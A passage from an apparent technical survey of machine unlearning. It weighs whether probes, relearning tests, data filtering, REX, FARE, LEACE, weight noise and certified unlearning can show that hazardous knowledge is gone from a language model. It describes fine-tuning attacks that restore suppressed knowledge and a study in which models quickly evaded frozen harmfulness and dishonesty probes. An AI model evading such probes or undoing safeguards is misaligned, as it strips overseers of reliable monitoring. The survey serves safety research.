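Rupa and Andy also found a fresh probe that got every held-out passage wrong. Reversing each answer makes it 100% accurate, so an auditor would be mistaken to read 0% accuracy as complete erasure. Part of this result could be an artefact of testing on one passage at a time. If training has made the two groups equal on average, leaving out a passage shifts the average of the rest of its group away from it, which pushes the probe towards the wrong answer. The result matters for PARS because PARS rewards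 a high probe loss, and a probe that is confidently wrong has a very high loss but can still carry all the information.

Even updating the probes throughout training doesn't guarantee that the model loses the information they detect. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes models trained against probes for harmfulness and dishonesty. Models quickly evaded frozen probes without changing their behaviour. Continuously updated probes did improve behaviour, but a new probe could still detect the property about as well as in the original model. The researchers wanted that outcome because it lets developers keep monitoring the model. Their objective only required activations to be on the safe side of the probe's boundary, so the result doesn't directly apply to PARS.

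### The case from relearning and membership tests

Reisizadeh and colleagues can reasonably reply that they did not judge PARS by its probes alone. It also did best, or tied for best, on tests not used in its training, including relearning, an automated jailbreak and a membership test. If PARS only trained models to defeat its own probes, there would be no particular reason for those models to resist further training better than models trained with SAM. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-based Preference Optimization* (2026) draws on other studies to argue that changing hidden features can make forgetting more durable than changing outputs.

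The strongest support for this comes from the verbatim results on MUSE. After 75 steps of relearning, PARS scored 26.8 and the next-best method scored 39.5, a gap that is probably too large to be chance. The four-point lead in factual recall is within sampling error for 100 questions, and PARS had no lead on TOFU and only small margins on the jailbreak tests. Relearning also used part of the forget set, so a model could memorise the text afresh. Gradient difference scored 73.2 on verbatim recall after relearning, well above the original model's 56.3. Deeb and Roger's retraining test avoids this problem.

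The membership test is weaker support than it appears. Min-K%++ measures how probable a model makes the least likely tokens of a text, in standard deviations from the average for each position. On the TOFU forget set, the original model scored −1.8, the other unlearned models between −3.1 and −6.3, and PARS −104.6. Reisizadeh and colleagues treat lower scores as better. But Lee, Huang and colleagues argue in *MUSE* (2024) that an unlearned model should score like one retrained without the forget set, because abnormally improbable text also reveals what the developer removed. A model that makes the forget set this improbable while handling ordinary text normally must still distinguish the two. Chen, Pal and colleagues found in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (2026) that unlearning often leaves such traces, which a simple classifier can detect even in answers to unrelated prompts.

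Reisizadeh and colleagues write that PARS provides "significantly stronger guarantees of erasure" under probing and relearning attacks. The phrase describes test results, since PARS does not appear in their theorem and they prove no limit on what the hidden states of a PARS-trained model contain. They ran PARS only on TOFU's invented authors and MUSE's news articles, not on WMDP, so none of the results concern hazardous knowledge.

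## Models with zero measured information that relearn quickly

Suppose an auditor had a proved upper bound on the information in a model, which PARS does not provide, and the bound was exactly zero. Someone could still train the hazardous knowledge back into an open-weight model, so the auditor would also want to know how long that takes. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that zero information does not guarantee slow relearning. In their example, a model with no information about a task learns it perfectly in one training update.

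Resistance here means the number of updates an attacker needs to bring the model's loss on the hazardous task below a chosen threshold. A certificate based on information would have to guarantee a minimum number of updates for every model with a given information value.

### Two quantities that can be zero

The proof covers two kinds of information. One is I(D;Θ), where Θ is the model's weights and D is a randomly drawn set of hazardous documents that could have been in the training data. I(D;Θ) is zero if the developer excludes all of D and the documents are independent of everything the model trained on. This condition resembles Deeb and Roger's definition of removal, with documents in place of the true answer to a question, and I(D;Θ) is just as impractical to measure.

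I(D;Θ) is the information that the model's weights Θ carry about the hazardous documents D, and I(Y;Z) is the information that its representation Z carries about the answer Y. Either can be zero when the other is not. If a model was never trained on the documents, I(D;Θ) is zero, but the model may have learned enough from other text to answer correctly, in which case I(Y;Z) is not zero. An unlearned model's representation may carry no information about the answer while its weights still depend on the documents.

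### Learning the task in one update

In Rosati and colleagues' example both quantities are zero. The input X is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the correct answer Y is simply X. The model has one weight for this task, a, and its representation is

Z = aX

The developer releases it with a = 0, so Z is 0 for every input and I(Y;Z) = 0. Since X² is always 1, the squared loss is the same for every example:

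½(aX − X)² = ½(a − 1)²

The slope of this loss at a = 0 is −1. Gradient descent subtracts the slope times the step size, so with a step size of 1 the new weight is 0 − (−1) = 1. The representation is now X, which is always the right answer. A single labelled example is enough, because all examples give the same loss.

The other quantity, I(D;Θ), is also zero if the model has a second weight for some useful task and training changes only that weight, using harmless data. The hazardous data then has no influence on either weight. The attacker's update changes only a and leaves the useful skill intact.

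A certificate that covers this model can guarantee only that relearning takes at least one update, which is true of any model that can't already do the task. The example is artificially easy, since the input reveals the answer and the step size is ideal. The proof still holds because one counterexample is enough to refute a guarantee about all models with zero information. But the example doesn't show how often real models behave like this.

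A model with zero information may also fail to relearn at all. Suppose the representation is abX, where a and b are trainable weights. The model outputs zero for every input both when a = 0 and b = 1 and when a = 0 and b = 0. In the first case, one update again restores the task. In the second, the gradient is zero for both weights, so gradient descent never changes them, although an attacker could get it started by nudging the weights.

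A model can also contain information that doesn't speed up relearning. Suppose a model has one weight, starting at 0, and trains with a step size of 0.1 on one hazardous example whose label, +1 or −1, was set by a coin toss. The weight becomes +0.1 or −0.1. The model then trains on 100 harmless examples with the label 0, each of which shrinks the weight by 10%, leaving it at about +0.0000027 or −0.0000027. In exact arithmetic, the weight still holds the full bit of information about the toss, because its sign matches the label. But an attacker retraining the model would need practically as many updates as for a model that never saw the example. If the hazardous example had come last, the attacker would have needed one fewer update.

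### The same function in different weights

Different sets of weights can compute the same function. Replacing one such set with another leaves I(Y;Z) unchanged if the representation stays the same. If the replacement is reversible, I(D;Θ) also stays the same, because each set of weights determines the other, and by the data processing inequality neither can contain more information about D than the other.

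Models that compute the same function can learn at different speeds, because gradient descent updates the weights, not the function itself. Adding a fixed multiplier s to the one-weight example makes the representation saX. When a = 0, the output is zero for any s. At a step size of 1, each update closes a fraction s² of the remaining gap between the output and the right answer. One update closes the whole gap if s = 1 but only 1% of it if s = 0.1, in which case getting within 1% of the right answer takes 459 updates.

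An attacker who noticed this could use a step size of 100, and the second model would also learn in one update. Its apparent resistance comes from a mismatch between the weights and the step size. A certificate that depends only on information must assign the same number to all equivalent forms of a model, so it can't guarantee more resistance than the form that relearns fastest has.

Rosati and colleagues built a similar case by adding layers that sort news stories into four topics to Pythia-160M, a small language model. Every version they released had identical outputs and exactly zero information in its final representation. The median run reached 70% accuracy after one update at full scale and after 306 updates at a fiftieth of that scale. At smaller scales, no run reached that accuracy within 500 updates. Adjusting the learning rate would restore the fast version exactly.

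They also tested a model that had actually gone through unlearning, a very small version of BERT trained to tell world news from business news and then to forget the difference. A linear probe's estimate of the usable information in the last layer fell from 0.457 to 0.115 nats, yet the model relearned the task in 252 updates on average. A network with random weights had a slightly higher estimate, 0.140 nats, but did not learn the task within 1,000 updates. Ranking the two models by this estimate would therefore put their relearning risk in the wrong order.

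A copy of BERT that had never been trained on the news task needed only 75 updates. The comparison is imperfect because this copy was also much worse at the topics the unlearned model had kept. Still, general language training seems to be enough for fast learning here, even without knowledge of the task. In a single run, rewriting the unlearned model in an equivalent form cut relearning from 280 updates to 25.

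### Deep Ignorance

Keeping hazardous text out of the training data is the most direct way to make I(D;Θ) small. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch this way, on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter removed any document containing at least two of 6,178 technical terms, which was about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. On a labelled test set, the list of terms caught 98% of the hazardous documents but also many harmless ones.

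Filtering hardly changed the models' scores on general tests. On all the WMDP biology questions, the strictly filtered model scored 39.9% and the unfiltered one 52.8%. These scores overstate what both models know, since always picking the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed 405 questions that three other models all answered correctly from the answer choices alone. On the remaining 868, the filtered model scored 34.7% and the unfiltered one 43.2%.

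They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 305 million tokens of relevant scientific papers, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' biology scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text. The Wikipedia result is good evidence that the filtered models were not just hiding the knowledge.

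O'Brien and colleagues treat filtering as an incomplete defence. They write that 10,000 fine-tuning steps is not very much, because anyone able to run 100 could probably run thousands. They expect the shortage of high-quality hazardous data to be the bigger obstacle. The filtered models could also answer questions about a hazardous passage when it was in the prompt, and no limit on the information in the weights would prevent that.

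### The retest

In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues published a retest of the strictly filtered and unfiltered models. They trained each one on 1,172 WMDP biology questions, in 293 updates, and tested it on 100 others. They also trained an equivalent form of each model, which had different weights but gave the same outputs before retraining. Making these forms required no additional training or data. The results are averages over three runs:

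| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Median updates to reach 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, equivalent form | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, equivalent form | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

The filtered model in its equivalent form caught up with the unfiltered one on the training questions. The unfiltered model's equivalent form, chosen to slow learning, learned more slowly than the filtered model and ended with a lower held-out score, even though no one had removed any knowledge from it. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance results O'Brien and colleagues reported are "simply artifacts of the parameterization chosen to represent the model". They add that filtering may provide little or no resistance once parameterization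 is accounted for.

The last row of the table shows convincingly that slow relearning in one training set-up is poor evidence of missing knowledge. The data don't fully support the broader conclusion. On held-out questions, which test more than memory of the training set, the filtered model was still 6 points behind. With only 100 questions, each score has a sampling error of about 10 points either way, and averaging over runs doesn't remove it because all the runs used the same questions. Chance could explain the remaining gap, but also much of the filtered model's improvement from 45.3% to 54.0%.

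The comparison is also uneven. Rosati and colleagues tested the filtered model in a faster form but the unfiltered model only in a slower one. By their own argument, resistance depends on the fastest form an attacker can reach, so both models should be compared at their fastest. In that comparison, the unfiltered model might have pulled ahead again.

Finally, the retest attacked the model by training it on a small set of benchmark questions, while O'Brien and colleagues had used a large collection of scientific papers. A weakness in the test with benchmark questions does not establish that the result with scientific papers was an artefact, and elsewhere Rosati and colleagues limit their conclusion to "these runs and budget". O'Brien and colleagues do not seem to have replied publicly.

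### Other measurements of filtered models

Two other studies used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In both, the attacker used whichever learning rate worked fastest for each model. This avoids the simplest version of the problem that Rosati and colleagues describe, but neither study tested equivalent forms.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found that filtering alone gave little protection. Their largest model had about 1 billion parameters and trained on roughly 20 billion tokens, in a dataset that left out the most medical fifth of the text. After fine-tuning on only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. Some of this recovery may come from learning vocabulary and style, which a model can pick up faster than medical facts.

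The paper's own method, DETER, filters the data in the same way but occasionally trains the model to predict some of the removed medical text badly. The resulting model needed about 2.1 million tokens to catch up, 20 times as many as the filtered model. It relearned more slowly even though its weights depended more on the removed documents, which the filtered model had never seen.

Rathi and Radford (2026) found in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that filtering out individual medical words and phrases worked better than filtering out whole documents. With words and phrases filtered out, their largest model (1.8 billion parameters) needed 13 times as much fine-tuning as one unlearned with RMU to match an unfiltered model. With whole documents filtered out, it needed only 1.5 times as much.

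### Knowledge inferable from harmless text

A filter can remove every hazardous paper from the training data and still leave a model able to answer hazardous questions. Someone who has never seen the product of 417 and 86 can calculate it after learning arithmetic from other examples. In the same way, a model might combine general biology with ordinary laboratory methods and reach a conclusion that appeared only in the excluded papers. I(D;Θ) would be zero because the weights do not depend on those papers, but the model would still have the knowledge.

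How much this matters depends on the kind of knowledge. Nobody can infer an arbitrary fact, such as an invented person's birthday, so removing every mention of it removes the fact. A skill is different because many harmless texts can contribute to it. O'Brien and colleagues similarly suspect that filtering works for precise scientific knowledge found in few documents, but not for tendencies such as toxic language.

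Real collections of text also break the assumption that hazardous and harmless documents are independent. If a harmless review article summarises a removed paper, the weights can depend on the paper even though the model never trained on it. Some hazardous text will also get past the filter. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. They warn that more capable models might learn a dangerous skill from a few examples the filter misses.

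Their filter, like most, searches for text about the unwanted subject. They would rather remove the text that most improves the unwanted ability, but text can build an ability without mentioning the subject, and such text is harder to identify.

### REX and removable experts

Developers can't filter hazardous text out of the training data once they have trained a model on it. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, propose REX, which moves the hazardous knowledge into a part of the model that developers can delete. It works on mixture-of-experts models, in which many layers contain a set of small networks called experts and a router that sends each token to a few of them. REX adds eight new experts to each of these layers. Hazardous text then updates only the new experts, while general text updates only the old ones. Before release, the developer deletes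 the new experts and applies a light version of RMU to suppress the remaining hazardous knowledge.

Jin and colleagues report that this removal persists after fine-tuning. After 250 million tokens of general instruction data, the WMDP biology score of a Qwen3.5 model treated with REX rose from 32.4% to 42.8%. The score of the same model unlearned with RMU alone rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original 83.2%. However, REX lowered the model's MMLU score from 82.4% to 77.2% before fine-tuning.

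However, the 42.8% comes from fine-tuning by the developer, with the new experts still in place. They absorb much of the hazardous knowledge that training would otherwise restore, and the developer deletes them afterwards. Someone who downloads the released model doesn't have those experts. Jin and colleagues also fine-tuned models after the deletion, which is closer to what such a person could do. These are the scores on WMDP biology:

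| Model | Original | New experts deleted | After RMU as well | Fine-tuned after deletion | Fine-tuned before deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2% | 62.9% | 32.4% | 63.0% | 42.8% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 64.3% | 29.6% | 64.6% | 55.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9% | 70.2% | 33.6% | 55.7% | 41.3% |

For Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, fine-tuning after deletion brought the score back almost exactly to where it had been before RMU. Fine-tuning seems to have undone RMU's suppression but not the effect of the deletion. The fine-tuning data contained no life-science subsets, so the models probably did not learn the biology from scratch. Much of that knowledge must still have been in the weights that REX keeps.

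The deletion looks more durable, since these two models stayed about 20 points below their original scores. But Jin and colleagues did not fine-tune on biology text, so their results don't show how quickly an attacker with such text could restore the rest.

### What a guarantee of slow relearning would need

Rosati and colleagues describe their result as a limit on certification by information alone, "not on the usefulness of unlearning or filtering". Both methods can slow an attack by raising the model's starting loss or by changing how its weights respond to training. To guarantee a delay, a developer would need to prove a limit on an attacker's progress per update that holds throughout the attack, for every learning rate and every equivalent form of the model the attacker might use.

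The proven bound on relearning time is an upper bound, but a developer needs a lower bound, meaning a number of updates that is certain to be too few for the attacker. If the loss stays steep enough during training, each update reduces it by at least a fixed fraction, which gives a number of updates that is certain to be enough.

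## Representations built so that a bound can be proved

A developer can get a useful upper bound by designing the representation so that the same values recur in a sample. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) does this for data about people. It allows only a small number of representations and proves a limit on what any classifier can do with them, including one trained to discriminate.

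### FARE

FARE (Fairness with Restricted Encoders) uses a decision tree as its encoder. The tree applies a series of tests to each person's record and sorts them into one of k cells. Everyone in a cell gets the same representation. In one six-cell tree, for example, a single cell held everyone over 24 who had at least a bachelor's degree and worked in management, business or science. Training favours cells that help predict the task label but contain an even mix of the protected groups.

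With so few values, it is easy to describe the best possible adversary. For each cell, it guesses the group whose members are more likely to land there. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two groups, is

½ × sum over cells of max( P(cell | group 0), P(cell | group 1) )

An auditor can estimate these probabilities by counting people. The procedure puts a confidence interval around the overall size of each group, then around the mix of groups in every cell, and finally around the average over cells. Each step uses different data, and the tree is fixed before the last two steps. Together, the three intervals give an upper limit on the adversary's balanced accuracy that holds with 95% confidence.

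Jovanović and colleagues use this to limit unfairness, which they measure as the difference between the two groups' rates of positive decisions from a classifier. That difference is at most 2b − 1, where b is the best adversary's balanced accuracy, because decisions that differ between the groups can also be used to guess the group.

The same counts can be used to calculate an upper bound on mutual information. Suppose there are ten cells with 1,000 sampled people each, and 55% of the people in every cell belong to one of two groups. If these shares were exact and the groups were equally large overall, the cell would carry 1 − h(0.55) = 0.007 bits about the group. With 96% confidence for all ten cells at once, the true shares are at most about 59.5%, so the certified upper bound is 0.026 bits. With only 100 people per cell, the shares could be as high as 69%, and the bound rises to 0.11 bits.

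On health records where the protected attribute was being over 60, a classifier trained on one FARE representation reached a task accuracy of 79.3%. Its measured unfairness was 26.2% and the certified limit was 39.1%, which means no adversary can use the representation to identify the age group with a balanced accuracy above 70%. Jovanović and colleagues then trained 24 other classifiers on the same representation, half of which were trained to be as unfair as possible. Some were much more unfair than the original classifier, but all stayed below the limit.

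The price of the guarantee depends on the number of cells:

| Most cells allowed | Setting | Task accuracy | Measured unfairness | Certified limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Favours fairness | 73.5% | 0.1% | 2.8% |
| 8 | Favours fairness | 77.3% | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| 50 | Favours fairness | 77.7% | 0.4% | 8.2% |
| 3 | Favours accuracy | 78.6% | 8.1% | 13.8% |
| 8 | Favours accuracy | 80.2% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
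| 50 | Favours accuracy | 81.2% | 5.8% | 30.3% |

In the setting that favours accuracy, going from 3 cells to 50 more than doubled the certified limit, even though the measured unfairness fell. Some of the gap between the two is statistical, because more cells leave fewer people in each. The rest may be real, since the measured classifier was trained only for its task and one designed to discriminate could be more unfair. On one new task, a classifier's measured unfairness was at most 5%, while the certified limit for the representation it used was 57%.

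The certificate assumes independent samples and applies only to the population they came from. When Jovanović and colleagues trained FARE on one year's census data and tested it on the next year's, the results got somewhat worse. The certificate also covers only people who see the cell and nothing else, so it doesn't limit what someone with the original records can infer.

### How many samples a finite representation needs

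A better procedure than FARE's might get a bound from less data. *Testing (Conditional) Mutual Information* (Seyfried, Sen and Tomamichel, 2025) works out how much data any method needs to distinguish zero mutual information from at least ε nats. The test may give either answer for values in between. If a reliable test of this kind reports independence, the auditor can conclude that the information is below ε.

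For K possible representations and M possible answers, with K at least as large as M, the number of samples needed is about

min( K^(3/4) M^(1/4) / ε , K^(2/3) M^(1/3) / ε^(4/3) )

Seyfried and colleagues prove that, up to constants and logarithmic factors, the number of samples this formula gives is enough and no test can work with fewer on the hardest distributions. Those distributions include common values that carry no information and act as noise.

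If there are 16 cells and four equally likely answers, a limit of ε = 0.01 nats would cap any decoder's accuracy at about 31%. The first expression is smaller in this case and gives 8 × 1.41 / 0.01, or about 1,100 questions, which is feasible for an audit.

For a full vector of 4,096 activations, which has 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible values, the second expression is smaller. With the same four answers and the same ε, it gives about 10¹³¹⁵⁵ questions. The observable universe has around 10⁸⁰ atoms, so no plausible constant or logarithmic factor would make the test possible.

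The formula can also be used to calculate how many cells a given number of questions would support. All 3,668 questions in the current WMDP benchmark would be enough for about 77 cells, or six bits per representation, and a million questions for about 136,000 cells, or 17 bits.

An audit that allows for harmless background knowledge needs more questions. Its target is the conditional mutual information I(Y;Z|B), where B records what that knowledge already predicts. If B has 16 categories, the small example needs about 9,000 questions instead of 1,100.

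### LEACE and linear critics

Another approach leaves the representation large and restricts the critic. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for changing activations so that linear predictors can't use them to detect a chosen concept. The formula relies on a theorem that this happens exactly when the average activation vector is the same for every value of the concept.

One direction of the proof uses Jensen's inequality. For a convex loss such as cross-entropy, replacing each vector with the average for its class never increases a linear predictor's average loss. If all the class averages are equal, this replacement makes every input identical, so the predictor can't beat a constant guess.

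To make the averages equal with the smallest possible change, LEACE replaces each vector x with

x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

where μ is the overall average. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the directions correlated with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. A concept with two values costs at most one direction, and one with four values at most three.

On short biographies encoded by BERT, LEACE reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender to chance. Accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. In V-information terms, linear classifiers could extract nothing about gender.

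After LEACE, a nonlinear test may still identify the group perfectly, and a linear cutoff may still beat chance. Suppose activations are single numbers and two groups are equally large. Group A is at −1 or +1 with equal probability, and group B is always at 0. Both averages are 0, so LEACE changes nothing. Checking whether the number is 0 identifies the group every time, so the representation carries the full bit. A single cutoff at 0.5 gives 75% accuracy, which the theorem allows because it concerns convex losses and accuracy isn't one. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) also notes that a linear score can still rank members of one group above the other after erasure. It distinguishes equal averages over all the data from equal averages within each class of the task, and LEACE does not ensure the latter.

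Real representations have the same problem. In *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022), removing two directions from a set of word vectors reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on gender from 100% to 50.2%, but the paper states that the method does not remove nonlinear information. The paper also offers a version for chosen kinds of nonlinear classifier (kernels). According to *LEACE*, erasers fitted to one kernel do not generalise well to others. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical edit can stop every nonlinear adversary without damaging the representation, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

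An auditor could, for example, apply LEACE to a model's representations of WMDP benchmark questions to remove the directions correlated with the correct answer letter, of which there are at most three. If the averages LEACE relies on were exact, no linear probe could then predict the letter with lower cross-entropy loss than a constant guess on that distribution of questions. The model's weights would still hold every fact they held before. With only a few hundred questions, the averages would be estimates, so the guarantee would not strictly apply to new questions.

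Erasing a concept can worsen the performance of a model that relies on it. *LEACE* tested this by erasing part-of-speech information (noun, verb and so on) at every layer of several language models. The loss of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69.

### Adding noise to the weights

Open-weight release calls for a bound on the weights themselves, and random noise can provide one. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, compare a network trained on all the data with one trained without the forget set, using the same random seed. Call the distance between their weights d. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every weight in both networks, then for a given seed the divergence between the two results is

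d² / 2σ² nats

The average of this over seeds and possible forget sets is an upper limit on the mutual information between the noisy weights and anything that depends on the forget set. By the data processing inequality, the limit applies to every attacker, regardless of computing power. Doubling the noise cuts the limit to a quarter.

In practice, Golatkar and colleagues add more noise to weights that matter less for the data to be kept. In a simple two-dimensional classification problem, less than 1 nat of information about the forgotten data remained. In deep networks, the upper bounds were much larger. For forgetting 100 images from CIFAR-10, the better of their two methods gave a bound of about 21,600 nats. The class labels of 100 images contain at most 230 nats, so the bound does not rule out that the weights still hold every label. At that noise level, test error was 20.9%, against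 14.6% for a network retrained without the images, and lowering the bound to 230 nats would take nearly ten times as much noise. For forgetting a whole class, the bound was about 371,500 nats.

These figures are also averages over three seeds. Calculating d requires the retrained network, which the developer could release instead. *Mixed-Privacy Forgetting in Deep Networks* (2020) later derives a bound for models with a convex, or bowl-shaped, loss and finds the same trade-off, in which more noise leaves less information but raises test error.

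### Certified unlearning

Certified unlearning borrows its guarantee from differential privacy, a mathematical standard for limiting what a computation reveals about individual records. For any outcome that an attacker might aim for,

P(outcome | unlearned model) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome | model that never saw the forget set) + δ

The same inequality holds with the two models swapped. The probabilities are over the randomness of training and noise, and the guarantee covers every dataset and every attacker. (Here ε is a privacy parameter, not an amount of information.)

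At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, if an attacker could answer a four-choice question correctly 25% of the time using a model that never saw the forget set, the attacker's success rate with the unlearned model is at most 68%. A secret that the attacker would otherwise guess one time in a million remains safe, because the chance of guessing it rises to at most about 13 in a million. But the guarantee is relative to the comparison model. If that model already allows 60% accuracy because the answers can be inferred from harmless text, the unlearned model may allow up to 85%.

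Most proofs of this kind need assumptions about the loss that deep networks violate. *WARP* (2025) calculates a value of ε for deep image classifiers but states that none of the formal conditions hold, so the value is only a way to set the amount of noise. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs no assumptions about the loss. The method first scales down the weights if their overall norm exceeds a set maximum. It then fine-tunes on the retained data, limiting the size of each gradient and adding Gaussian noise at every step. Because these steps never use the forget set, each one further obscures any information about it that remains in the weights.

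Koloskova and colleagues tested the method at ε = 1 on networks with about 4,000 and 20,000 parameters, with a random 10% of the data as the forget set. On CIFAR-10, unlearning followed by ordinary fine-tuning reached 50% accuracy after 23 passes through the data, compared with 30 for retraining from scratch. The unlearning itself reduced accuracy almost to zero. In the run they plot, each step also halves the existing weights, so after 30 steps the direct contribution of the original weights is about a billionth of what it was. They take the quick recovery as a sign that useful information survives, but some of the speedup may come from a better starting point for training.

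They also certified a larger network, but only by freezing its ResNet-18 image model, which was trained on public data, and unlearning just the small three-layer network on top. The certificate covers the whole model because the frozen part was never trained on the forget set. On CIFAR-100, this method reached 60% accuracy in 32 passes, compared with 34 passes for retraining.

Koloskova and colleagues name model size as a limitation. In the run they plot, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 per weight, and the original weight vector has a length of at most 20. The noise vector from one step has a length of about 35 across 20,000 weights, and would have a length of about 21,000 across 7 billion. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) adds noise to one block of weights at a time to reduce the damage. *SoK* (2026), a survey, still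 describes non-convex losses as a key barrier to certifying deep networks.

"High-dimensional" results in this field can sound more relevant to language models than they are. In *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions*, Pandey, Auddy and colleagues (2025) study generalised linear models, such as logistic regression, with about as many parameters as training examples. They show that earlier guarantees fail in this setting even for a standard form of linear regression, and prove that one correction step plus Gaussian noise is enough for certified unlearning. However, the number of deleted examples has to grow more slowly than the fourth root of the dataset's size. The fourth root of a million is about 32, whereas the stricter filter in *Deep Ignorance* would remove about 80,000 documents in a million.

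### Calculating information from output probabilities

An auditor can read a language model's next-token probabilities directly instead of estimating them. Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) use this in *Forgetting-MarI* to define an information measure that needs no critic. They average the model's next-token probabilities over the texts to keep, then over those texts and the forget set together. A coin toss decides which of the two averages to draw a token from, and the measure is the mutual information between the token and the toss. Unlearning trains the model to reduce this mutual information.

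If the measure is zero, nobody can tell from a token drawn this way which average it came from. A theorem extends this to detectors that check whether a model finds a text suspiciously easy to predict. It compares the model's average loss on a forgotten text with its loss on the same tokens when it is given a retained text as context. The two differ by at most

2√2 × √I / (γ(1 − α))

where I is the measure, α is the retained share of the text and γ is the lowest probability that the model gives any of the tokens in either context. With 90% of the text retained and γ = 0.01, keeping the difference below 0.1 nats requires I to be about a billionth of a nat. Language models often give a correct token a probability below 1%, which makes the requirement stricter still.

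The published algorithm also averages predictions over token positions, which gives a lower bound on the original measure. Suppose the model predicts "cat" and then "dog" for a retained text, and "dog" and then "cat" for a forgotten one. The averaged predictions are identical, so the measure is zero, but calculated position by position it is 0.31 bits. A certificate needs an upper bound, so even an exact calculation of the averaged measure is not enough.

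In tests on GPT-2 Large and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the unlearned models nearly matched models that had never been fine-tuned on the forget set. A detector of training data gave the unlearned GPT-2 Large nearly the same score as a model never fine-tuned on that set. But the measure covers only outputs on chosen texts, not hidden states or weights.

The method is also designed to keep whatever the retained texts support. If two newspapers report the same event and only one article must be removed, the model should lose that article's phrasing and keep the facts. This makes sense for copyright, but to remove hazardous knowledge, a developer must remove the facts too.

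### Can these guarantees cover hazardous knowledge?

The guarantees apply to different things:

| Method | What it limits | Data covered | Attackers covered | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARE | Unfairness of any classifier | The sampled population | Anyone who sees only the cell | Independent samples, few cells |
| LEACE | Linear V-information about a labelled concept | The distribution used to fit it | Linear predictors with a convex loss | Exact averages and covariances |
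| Golatkar and colleagues' noise | Information about the forget set in the weights | An average over forget sets and training runs | Anyone with the weights | Known distance to the retrained weights |
| Koloskova and colleagues' unlearning | Change in the probability of any outcome | Any dataset with a listed forget set | Anyone with the weights | Clipping and noise at every step |
| Forgetting-MarI | Differences in average output probabilities | The texts in the calculation | Detectors that use the model's token probabilities | A minimum probability for every token |

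FARE's approach could work for a system whose entire output is a short label, such as a tool that approves or rejects laboratory orders. A yes-or-no reply carries at most one bit whatever the model knows, although a thousand replies could carry a thousand bits. With free text, the number of possible outputs soon becomes too large. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so by Seyfried and colleagues' formula, testing a single output token against four possible answers would take about a million questions, and testing two tokens together would take about 5 billion.

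A small set of cells inside the model would not protect an open-weight release either. Someone with the weights can read the activations before they reach the cells, just as they can skip a LEACE edit. The noise-based guarantees hold even against someone with the weights, but nobody has shown that a large language model would remain useful with the noise these guarantees require.

A hazardous subject also has no fixed boundary. FARE and LEACE need a label for every example, and the other methods need a list of texts. Experts will disagree about which virology textbooks, vaccine papers and laboratory manuals belong on the list. A bound for one set of questions doesn't cover an attacker who asks different ones.

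Even a perfect guarantee that listed documents no longer influence a model would not show that the model has lost knowledge of their subject. Koloskova and colleagues aim to remove the influence of particular training examples, which they distinguish from removing a topic such as Harry Potter. If a hundred documents explain the same technique and the developer deletes ninety-nine, certified unlearning can succeed completely and still leave knowledge of the technique in the model.

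Developers of language models already have an exact way to remove the influence of listed documents. Koloskova and colleagues note that retraining from scratch without the forget set satisfies their definition with ε and δ both zero, and filtering the data before training achieves the same without a second run. Filtering adds no noise and works for a model of any size. A bound on the weights cannot resolve the remaining uncertainty about which documents the filter should have removed.
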